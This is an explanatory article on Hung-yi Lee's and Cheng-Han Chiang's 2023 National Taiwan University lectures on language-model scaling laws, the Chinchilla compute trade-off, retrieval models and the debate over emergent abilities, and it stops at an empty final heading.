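# Hung-yi Lee's 2023 lectures on scaling laws and emergent abilities

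## The 2023 course and the terms it uses

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor at National Taiwan University in Taipei who teaches machine learning in Mandarin and publishes his lectures online. In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, his machine learning course covered what happens to language models, the programs behind such chatbots, as developers make them larger and train them on more text. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors shrink as its size and training data grow. Emergent abilities are those that are absent in small models and present in large ones. In U-shaped scaling, performance on certain tasks falls as models grow and then rises again. Lee gave a lecture on large models and large data, and his student Cheng-Han Chiang (姜成翰) gave the lecture that covers the mathematics of scaling laws on 28 April 2023.

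### Who could follow it

The class met on Friday afternoons. In the course-rules slides, *2023 機器學習課程規定*, Lee (2023) promised a live stream and a recording of every lecture and told students they could complete the course online. There was no exam. Students picked from fifteen assignments, and their best ten counted. Google Colab, an online service for running code, was enough for every assignment. Lee said the course could be a student's first in machine learning and described it as "buffet style", meaning it covered many topics but few in depth. It still assumed calculus, linear algebra, probability and the ability to read and write Python.

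Places for credit went mainly to students of electrical engineering and computer science. Students from most other colleges competed for thirty places through their results on the first assignment. Everybody else could audit, and Lee told auditors that enrolling would make little difference to what they learned, because the lectures and assignments were already public.

It is hard to establish how many people watched the lectures. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub compiled Lee's course materials from 2021 to 2023, and the collection's popularity is an indirect sign. It had 6,586 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 1,637 copies in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lhy_Machine_Learning*. Those numbers reflect programmers who wanted slides and homework from all three years, so they can't be used to estimate the audience for any one lecture.

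Students learned the standard material by watching older videos on their own. In class, Lee usually spent about an hour on something new, with a focus on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), or gave the time to an invited speaker. This hour was not directly connected to the homework. For example, on 28 April, when Chiang spoke about language models, the course website, National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2023 Spring* (2023), listed the new assignment as auto-encoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it.

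### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model takes some text and predicts what comes next. National Taiwan University's *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術*, a set of slides on the key technology behind ChatGPT from the 2023 course, compares this to 文字接龍, a word-chain game. In its example, the question is which peak is Taiwan's highest, and the answer is 玉山 ("Jade Mountain"). The model first produces 玉. The program adds that character to the end of the question and feeds the longer text back into the model, which then produces 山. The model writes an essay the same way, one piece at a time.

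To learn this, a model needs examples of text paired with the correct continuation. Human teachers can write only a limited number of these pairs, and a model that learned about Taiwan's highest peak from them might still be unable to name the world's. Ordinary internet text provides many more pairs without a teacher, because any sentence can be split at any point, with the words before the split serving as the question and the next word as the answer. Training on a large amount of such text is called pre-training, the "P" in ChatGPT.

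The pieces are tokens. A token may be a Chinese character, an English word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. The model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Lee's 2025 lecture on the principles of generative AI, *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理*, used the characters 人工 ("artificial") as an example. There, 智, the first character of "intelligence", has a probability of 0.5, and 呼, the first character of "respiration", has 0.2. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. Lee reassured his students that a question about mountains would hardly ever get the answer "sandwich" (三明治), because 三 is so unlikely to be the first character of the answer.

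Generating text token by token also avoids having to choose among all possible texts at once, which would be unmanageable. In *什麼是生成式人工智慧？*, Lee counted the possible Chinese texts of 100 characters. With 1,000 common characters to choose from at each position, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe, so no developer could write down the good ones in advance. Yet the belief that ChatGPT gives canned replies was common enough to come first in *對 ChatGPT 的常見誤解*, the National Taiwan University course's slides on popular misunderstandings of the chatbot.

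A language model turns the text so far into probabilities using a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Lee explained them with school algebra. Suppose that y = ax + b, that an input of 4 should give 5, and that an input of 2 should give −1. The only values that fit are a = 3 and b = −7. Those two numbers are the parameters, and machine learning is a way of finding them automatically. A model that tells cats from dogs might have tens of thousands of parameters, while language models have billions. The size of a model means its number of parameters, N.

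With so many parameters nobody can solve for them exactly, so training begins with poor values and improves them little by little. That requires a measure of how wrong the model is, the loss. National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型的學習歷程*, slides from 2025 on how language models learn, have a model complete the phrase "Taiwan's highest mountain is". It gives 玉 a probability of 0.73, 大 0.18 and 人 0.09. Ideally 玉 would have 1 and the others 0. The usual measure of the gap is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction comes to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

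- with 0.73 on the correct token, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31;
- had the model given it only 0.09, the loss would be about 2.41;
- had the model given it 1, the loss would be 0.

The pre-training loss is the average next-word prediction loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. No model can reach zero on real text. After "artificial", the next word is sometimes "intelligence" and sometimes "respiration", and a model that puts all its probability on one will be badly wrong when the other appears.

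Two more quantities complete the set. D is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In his April lecture, Chiang (姜, 2023), in *Selected Topics on Large Language Models*, used a standard approximation for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies and adds about once per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The same number of operations could also train a model twice as large on half as much text. The scaling-law formula in Chiang's lecture gives the loss for each, which shows which of the two is lower.

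### What "large" meant in 2019 and in 2024

The size of model called "large" has grown quickly. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, about thirteen times as many, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion, more than a hundred times GPT-2's count. The training text also grew, but more slowly, from 5 gigabytes to 40 and then to about 570.

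Lee joked about this in February 2024, when he introduced a new course on generative AI. His students were going to train a model with 7 billion parameters as homework. Lee wrote in *生成式人工智慧導論* that training one is no big deal today, but if you travelled back to 2019 … He left the sentence unfinished, beside links to his own lecture from that year and to news reports about GPT-2. The next slide borrows from the Japanese animated series *Frieren*, in which a demon wakes after eighty years under a magical seal to find that his once unstoppable killing spell is now basic magic that every apprentice learns. Lee labelled the demon GPT-2 and the two heroines "you, taking this course".

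The comparison slightly overstates what the students did, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 from scratch. Lee's assignments ran on Colab or Kaggle, a similar service, and the hardest required at least several hours. By the formula above, pre-training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a generous estimate for a free online notebook, this would take about sixteen months. The homework is therefore feasible only if students start from a model that someone else has pre-trained and adjust it further. The change between 2019 and 2024 was partly in hardware and technique and partly that companies had begun to give away pre-trained models.

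Lee also told his new students about a conversation after one of the 2023 classes. Someone had asked him how to make a machine sort articles into categories. He gave the textbook answer, which was to prepare labelled data and train a model on it, and then asked why the person wanted to know. When the person said it was for a start-up, Lee told them to forget that answer and use ChatGPT, which could replace a purpose-built classifier if given an instruction and a list of categories. Lee's 2024 course, unlike the 2023 one, required no mathematics or programming.

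### The two lectures

The Mandarin title of Lee's own lecture appears to be 「大模型 + 大資料 = 神奇結果？」 ("large model + large data = magical results?"), though the exact wording and the date are uncertain. The lecture seems to have had three parts: the "moment of sudden insight" (頓悟時刻) of large models, how much data is enough, and an alternative based on retrieval. The most complete written record is a page of notes on Juejin, a Chinese site for programmers, titled *Generative learning (3)*. The note-taker covers the same three subjects in the same order but does not name Lee, so the link to his lecture is an inference. The notes are also very brief, and their headings are weak evidence of what the lecturer argued.

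The notes begin with large models, covering emergent abilities, several techniques that help only once a model is big enough, and the tasks with U-shaped results. The middle part covers how developers prepare training text, how the amount of text has grown, and how data trades off against model size. It then describes ways to improve a model without more pre-training text, such as instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses.

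The retrieval-based alternative in *Generative learning (3)* is the kNN ("k nearest neighbours") language model. An ordinary model stores facts, such as those about Taiwan's mountains, only in its parameters. A kNN model also has a store of examples, each of which pairs a stretch of text, in numerical form, with the token that came next. Given a new text, the program finds the most similar stored stretches and calculates a second set of probabilities from the tokens that followed them, giving closer matches more weight. It then combines the two sets in a weighted sum. If the ordinary model gives 玉 a probability of 0.73, the stored examples give it 0.95 and the two have equal weight, the result is 0.84.

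The store can be much larger than the text on which the model trained, so a developer can add information without adding parameters or training again. This qualifies the idea that better results need a larger model. However, the program has to search the store for every token it produces, which the notes call extremely time-consuming. The notes end with RETRO, the retrieval-enhanced transformer, which feeds the passages it finds into the network itself.

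Chiang's lecture is much better documented, since his slides survive with his name and the date on them. He organised it around what language models can and cannot do, where to spend resources in training them, and what to use them for. The first part surveys benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models. GLUE, from 2018, mostly tests linguistic understanding, for instance whether two sentences mean the same thing. MMLU, from 2020, has 57 tasks that range from abstract algebra to international law. BIG-bench, from 2022, has more than 200, and in one of them the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, such as a rabbit, a fox, a police car and a city for *Zootopia*. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, while a benchmark score measures how often it gets a particular kind of question right.

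The part on training starts with the difficulty of choosing settings for a large model. Developers of a small model can train it many times with different settings and keep the best version, but this is close to impossible with a large one because a single run costs so much. Chiang gave this as the reason for scaling laws. Researchers train many cheaper models, look for a simple rule in the results, and use that rule to choose the settings for the expensive one.

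## How to divide computing power between model size and data

A developer who gets ten times as much compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do some of both. In 2020 the accepted answer was to spend most of it on size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law: every doubling of a quantity multiplies the loss by the same factor. With plenty of text available, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They then worked out how the best model size and amount of text grow with compute:

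N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommends that with ten times the compute, a model should be about 5.4 times larger but be trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper says that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

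Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not hold forever. If the amount of text grows this slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The correction came in 2022, before anybody had tested the laws at that scale.

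### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models had too few parameters and very large ones used up the budget before training on much data. Third, they fitted a formula to the final losses, which is the method Chiang taught.

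The exponent for model size came out at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, against Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and training data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. By the same estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what OpenAI had used.

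Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the decline ends when the training text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, and the amount needed seemed to rise slowly as budgets grew. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

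DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Skilled forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of Gopher's computation to produce each token.

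This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it comes from comparing only two big models. DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and changed the tokenizer slightly, so the different split may not explain the whole gap.

### Chiang's formula, step by step

In his April 2023 lecture, Chiang (姜) presented the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted:

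L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word of real text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the training text is finite. Chiang's slides leave the constants as letters, but Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

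Take the budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which pays for 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens:

- 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens gives 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536, or 2.58;
- 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens gives 1.69 + 0.280 + 0.651, or 2.62;
- 0.5 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens gives 1.69 + 0.448 + 0.442, or 2.58.

Doubling the model's size makes performance worse, while halving it makes almost no difference. The curve is quite flat near its lowest point, so a developer can miss the best size by some distance with little effect on performance.

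To find the bottom exactly, Chiang fixed the budget at C = 6ND. That makes D equal to C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, a one per cent increase in parameters and a one per cent increase in text would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives the expressions on his slide:

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

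D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and size and text grow together.

The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Its penalty for finite size is about 0.05 and its penalty for finite text is about 0.25, so adding parameters could lower the loss only slightly. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16. Its predicted total loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

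### Smaller models that are cheaper to run

Everything so far counts only training. A company trains a model once, but it pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. Chiang therefore asked how much extra text a smaller model would need to match the loss of the compute-optimal one. Let k_N be the fraction of the parameters that remain and k_D the factor by which the text must grow. Setting the two losses equal and solving for k_D gives an expression that contains the ratio of the size penalty to the text penalty. At the optimum that ratio is β/α, so it simplifies to

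k_D = [1 − (β/α) × (k_N^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β)

The budget has dropped out, along with A, B and E. The answer is the same for a small project and a large one.

For a model 70% smaller, k_N is 0.3. Then 0.3^(−0.34) is about 1.506, the bracket comes to 0.5834, and k_D is 6.85. The model trains on 6.85 times as much text, so training takes 0.3 × 6.85, or 2.06, times the original compute. This is an overhead of 106%, close to the 100% on Chiang's slide. A model 50% smaller needs 2.42 times the text and 1.21 times the compute, an overhead of only 21%.

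These results rest on constants that later turned out to be unreliable. One warning sign was the very narrow range that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the size exponent from the formula, 0.454 to 0.455, whereas their fixed-budget method gave 0.462 to 0.534. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI partly reconstructed the original data and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

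With the new constants, the model that is 70% smaller needs 8.71 times the text and 2.61 times the compute, which raises its compute overhead from 100% to about 160%. For the model that is 50% smaller, the overhead rises only from 21% to 26%. Chiang's argument still holds, but a large cut in size requires noticeably more extra compute than his slide indicated.

The refit has a larger effect on the optimum. At Gopher's budget, the published constants give 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. (Hoffmann and colleagues gave 40 billion parameters for this method; the published constants are rounded.) The refitted constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter, which is nearly the model DeepMind built. The correction therefore supports the Chinchilla rule.

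The extra training reduces total computation only if the model is used enough. With the refitted constants and Gopher's budget, the smaller model would have 22 billion parameters instead of 72 billion. Training it would take an extra 9.3 × 10²³ operations, and running it would save about 10¹¹ operations per token, at two operations per parameter. The savings would equal the extra training after about 9 trillion tokens. Thompson (2023), a commentator who keeps a public table of model sizes, estimated that ChatGPT produced 45 billion words a day in December 2022, or about 60 billion tokens. At that rate, ChatGPT would produce 9 trillion tokens in about five months.

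Below a minimum size, a model's size penalty alone exceeds the loss it has to match, so no amount of text can make up the difference. This minimum is about 10% of the optimal size with the published constants and 15% with the refitted ones.

### Textbooks and natural talent

By fall 2025, Lee was teaching the trade-off without the algebra. He told students that compute is limited and asked whether they would choose a model that has read more textbooks (讀過比較多教材) or one with more natural talent (天資比較聰明). Reading more textbooks stands for training on more data, which protects a model against overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern. Natural talent stands for having more parameters, which increases the number of functions the model could learn. His next slide showed the Chinchilla results, with "small data, large model" at one end and "large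 data, small model" at the other.

Lee also tried to help his audience imagine these amounts of text. Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Printed at 1,000 tokens a sheet, with 100 sheets to the centimetre, that text would make a stack 1,500 kilometres high, reaching well into space. Reading one sheet every ten seconds would take 4,756 years, so Lee said that someone who began in the Shang dynasty would still not have finished.

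Small models are now trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The figures in the last three rows below are from Thompson, and the Llama 3 row is for the version with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
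| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 |

These ratios don't refute Chinchilla. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, and developers of small models want them to be cheap to run. Alibaba used about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train Qwen3-0.6B. By the refitted formula, the same compute could have trained a 34-billion-parameter model to a clearly lower loss, but that model would need over fifty times as much compute per token to run. High ratios also occur mostly in small models. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters trained on the same 36 trillion tokens would have a ratio of 20.

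It is harder to know how much the last few trillion tokens helped. The refitted formula implies that doubling Qwen3-0.6B's training text again would lower its loss by only 0.005. But this estimate extends the formula to different text, and to more than 140 times as much as any of the original runs used, so it is a rough guide at best.

Researchers also disagree about the well-known 20:1 rule. Thompson cites a 2024 paper from Tsinghua University that put the best ratio at 192:1, and one from DeepSeek that found that the better the text, the more of any extra compute should go to model size.

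### Better results without a larger model

The 2023 outline *Generative learning (3)* lists data preparation among its topics but gives no details. Lee's 2025 slides mention DataComp, a project that tests ways of filtering a pool of 240 trillion tokens, and work in which a language model rewrites web pages into cleaner text.

Lee also described an experiment that helps explain why rewriting could be useful. Researchers pre-trained a model on short biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model got 0% right when each person had appeared in only one version of the text, and 96% when the same facts had appeared in several wordings and orders. Lee explained this with a fictional band. If the only text about a singer gives her name, then her school, then her club and finally her role, the model learns to produce the role at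 the end of that chain and may never connect it directly to her name. The token count, D, does not distinguish new facts from new wordings of old ones, but in this experiment the new wordings raised the model's accuracy.

Instruction tuning changes how a model uses what it has already learned. Lee noted in his spring 2024 slides that instruction tuning PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, took only 0.2% of the compute used for pre-training. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings as well as on example answers, so instruction tuning doesn't account for all of the improvement. The raters were also judging how well the answers followed instructions, so their preference isn't evidence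 that the smaller model knew as much or had a lower pre-training loss.

The method depends on good pre-training. Lee imagined a model that learns only from a few human-written examples, one of which asks for Taiwan's highest mountain. The model might learn that any question containing 最 ("most") has the answer 玉山 ("Jade Mountain"), and give that answer when asked for the world's deepest ocean trench. A pre-trained model starts with parameters that make it unlikely to learn such a crude rule.

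He supported this with an experiment by 劉記良 and 許宗嫄 on Chinese reading comprehension. A model pre-trained on 104 languages and then trained on the task only in English scored 78.8 out of 100 on the Chinese test, while a model trained on the task in Chinese without pre-training scored 78.1. Chiang's slides also show that after instruction tuning, larger models do better on tasks that weren't part of the tuning.

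Retrieval keeps some of the information outside the model's parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that RETRO's method, which feeds retrieved passages into the model, effectively increased the text seen in training about tenfold. They took this as another sign that developers had underestimated the importance of data.

Saving parameters this way adds computation at run time, which is what Chiang wanted to reduce. Suppose a kNN language model has a billion stored examples, each a list of 1,024 numbers. Comparing a new text with all of them takes about 2 × 10¹² operations for every token, a thousand times what a model with 1 billion parameters needs to make a prediction. Practical systems use an index to avoid most of these comparisons, but they still have to keep the whole store available. RETRO reduces the computation by searching once for each stretch of text.

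## Abilities that appear only in larger models

A developer can use the loss formula to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to multiply or pass a law exam. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models could not do a task at all and a larger one could. They called such abilities emergent. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the scores stay near the level of guessing and then rise steeply, so extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the rise.

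The pre-training loss falls a little with every increase in model size, while a test score can stay at zero through several tenfold increases in compute. Arithmetic makes up so little of the training text that learning it barely changes the loss.

Emergence is a difference between models of different sizes, so it is also distinct from sudden learning while a single model trains. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives an early example of sudden learning from OpenAI's first GPT. The researchers tested whether the model could judge the mood of a sentence by checking whether it predicted "very negative" or "very positive" next, and at some point in training its score jumped. In an extreme form called grokking, a model goes from chance to perfect answers, sometimes long after it has memorised its training examples.

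Chinese writers use 頓悟, the word for "sudden insight" in Lee's phrase 頓悟時刻 ("moment of sudden insight"), for both grokking and emergence. An undated blog post, *AI 的“灵光一闪”*, uses 顿悟 for grokking and 涌现 for emergence. But Wang Chi-Hao, an engineer, used 頓悟時刻 for emergence in slides dated 28 April 2023, where he put it above a figure from Wei and colleagues. Lee probably meant emergence too, since the outline that matches his lecture uses the English term "emergent ability".

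### Arithmetic and exam questions

One of the curves Wei and colleagues collected shows scores on a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations before their scores rose, so the threshold was about five times higher for LaMDA than for GPT-3.

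Another curve shows scores on MMLU, whose questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. The largest versions, with 70 to 280 billion parameters, scored far higher.

These curves have few points. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, with nothing in between, so steady improvement over that range would look like a sudden jump.

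The flat part of the curve can be misleading, as it was for the Word in Context test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google later got above chance with PaLM, which has the same general design and 540 billion parameters.

### Four techniques that depended on size

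*Generative learning (3)*, the 2023 outline, lists chain of thought, instruction tuning, scratchpads and calibration as things that "only work when models are large enough". They match the four panels of a figure in Wei and colleagues' paper. That paper also counts a technique as emergent if it helps large models but has no effect on small ones or harms them.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few worked examples in which the reasoning comes before the answer, so that it will reason the same way. In a problem from Wang's slides, Andy has 18 plants with 7 tomatoes each, dries half of the tomatoes and makes a third of the rest into sauce. A model that writes out the steps calculates that Andy starts with 126 tomatoes, has 63 left after drying, uses 21 for sauce and ends with 42. On mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in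 LaMDA models with at least 68 billion parameters.

Chiang's lecture was more cautious about chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Chiang showed gains on arithmetic and common-sense questions, then a slide headed "CoT does not always work". The model's reasoning sometimes included claims with no basis in the question, and its answers in those cases were mostly wrong. Even when the reasoning led logically to the answer, the answer was often wrong.

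Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at about 68 billion. However, another team soon found a similar benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Chiang reported that training on human ratings similarly lowered small models' scores on standard language tasks but raised those of larger ones.

A scratchpad is similar to chain of thought, but the developer trains the model to write down intermediate results instead of just showing it examples. In eight-digit addition, this helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, about a third the size of the first GPT. The threshold for instruction tuning was 1,700 times higher, so the model size needed varies widely between techniques.

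A well-calibrated model is, for example, right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Researchers at Anthropic compared two ways of measuring calibration. One used the probability that the model gave to the correct option relative to the others. In the other, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The second method was better only in the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters. This is evidence about when models can usefully judge their own answers, and doesn't show that smaller models were badly calibrated by other measures.

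### Ten steps and no partial credit

No available record shows how Lee explained the moment of sudden insight. According to the outline, performance rises rapidly once models reach a certain size, but the outline doesn't include a reason. Mandarin readers could already read about such abilities in an essay by 符, Khot and 彭 (2022), who pointed out that large models are expensive and hard to use, so researchers need clear reasons to switch to them.

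One possible explanation is that tests give no credit for partial progress. Wei and colleagues discuss this explanation, but it is unclear whether Lee taught it. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If it has the same chance p of getting each step right and mistakes are independent, its chance of a correct final answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (−ln p) | Accuracy on the whole task |
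|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% is a big improvement, but it would hardly show on a test of a hundred problems. Going from 90% to 99% raises the final score by 55 percentage points. The model improves steadily, but the score jumps because it is the product of ten probabilities. In practice, mistakes are not independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict any real model's scores.

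Wei and colleagues found some support for this. On six BIG-bench tasks with emergent scores, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But they considered the explanation incomplete at best, because many of their examples were classification tasks, such as Word in Context, where the model picks a single answer instead of writing out several steps that must all be correct. They also suggested that size could matter directly. A calculation with ten sequential steps may need a network with at least about ten layers, and a model with more parameters can store more facts.

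### The dispute over metrics

At the end of April 2023, while Lee's course was still running, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, the rule for turning a model's answers into a score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only an exactly correct answer counted, scores jumped with model size. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, they improved smoothly. A much larger set of questions also showed that small models were right more often than chance, which a short test could not detect.

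They then found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities across BIG-bench appeared under only two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. When they scored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score instead, which uses the probabilities the model gives to all the options, the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing an all-or-nothing metric.

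This is strong evidence that a sharp rise in scores doesn't require a sharp change inside the model. The rise still matters to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The evidence also doesn't prove that every ability improves smoothly under a better metric.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested that last point in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, scores rose steadily from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Models of different sizes with the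 same loss did about equally well.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount, and found the same threshold. The Brier score also improved faster below a loss of 2.2, but it had already been improving a little at higher losses.

That early improvement can be misleading. For one question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 1 has an average score of 1.5. If it instead gives every option 0.25, its score halves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the correct option.

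A comparison of two tests gives another reason to doubt that the metric explains everything. RACE, a reading test, has multiple-choice questions in much the same format as MMLU, and the researchers scored both by accuracy, but scores rose from the start on RACE and stayed flat on MMLU. Du and colleagues suspected that MMLU was simply harder. Wu and Lo (2024), of National Taiwan University, trace emergence to opposite trends on easy and hard questions.

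These results still show a late start more than a sudden leap, since scores climbed gradually past the threshold. The metric could explain the flat part for the word problems, because Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps and leave others.

### From thresholds in size to thresholds in loss

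Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition makes emergence more like sudden learning during training, because a model can reach the lower loss either by being larger or by training for longer.

It also explains why the model size at which an ability appears keeps changing. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula predicts a loss of 2.2 for a model with about 2.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, or for one with only about 0.8 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion. These sizes don't apply to Du's models, which used different text and tokens, but more training data also reduces the size those models need to reach a given loss.

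Small models can now do much of what the 2022 papers found only in large ones. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which were bigger, scored near chance. They thought better training text might be one reason. In 2023, the much smaller 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, using less compute.

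Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) says that Qwen3-0.6B scored about 53% on MMLU before instruction tuning. GPT-3, which has nearly 300 times as many parameters, scored 43.9%. But training Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 40% of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³, so the threshold has fallen far more in parameters than in compute. The compute figure also understates the computation behind the small model, because Alibaba used larger models to produce some of its training text. Newer training data may also contain old test questions.

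### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

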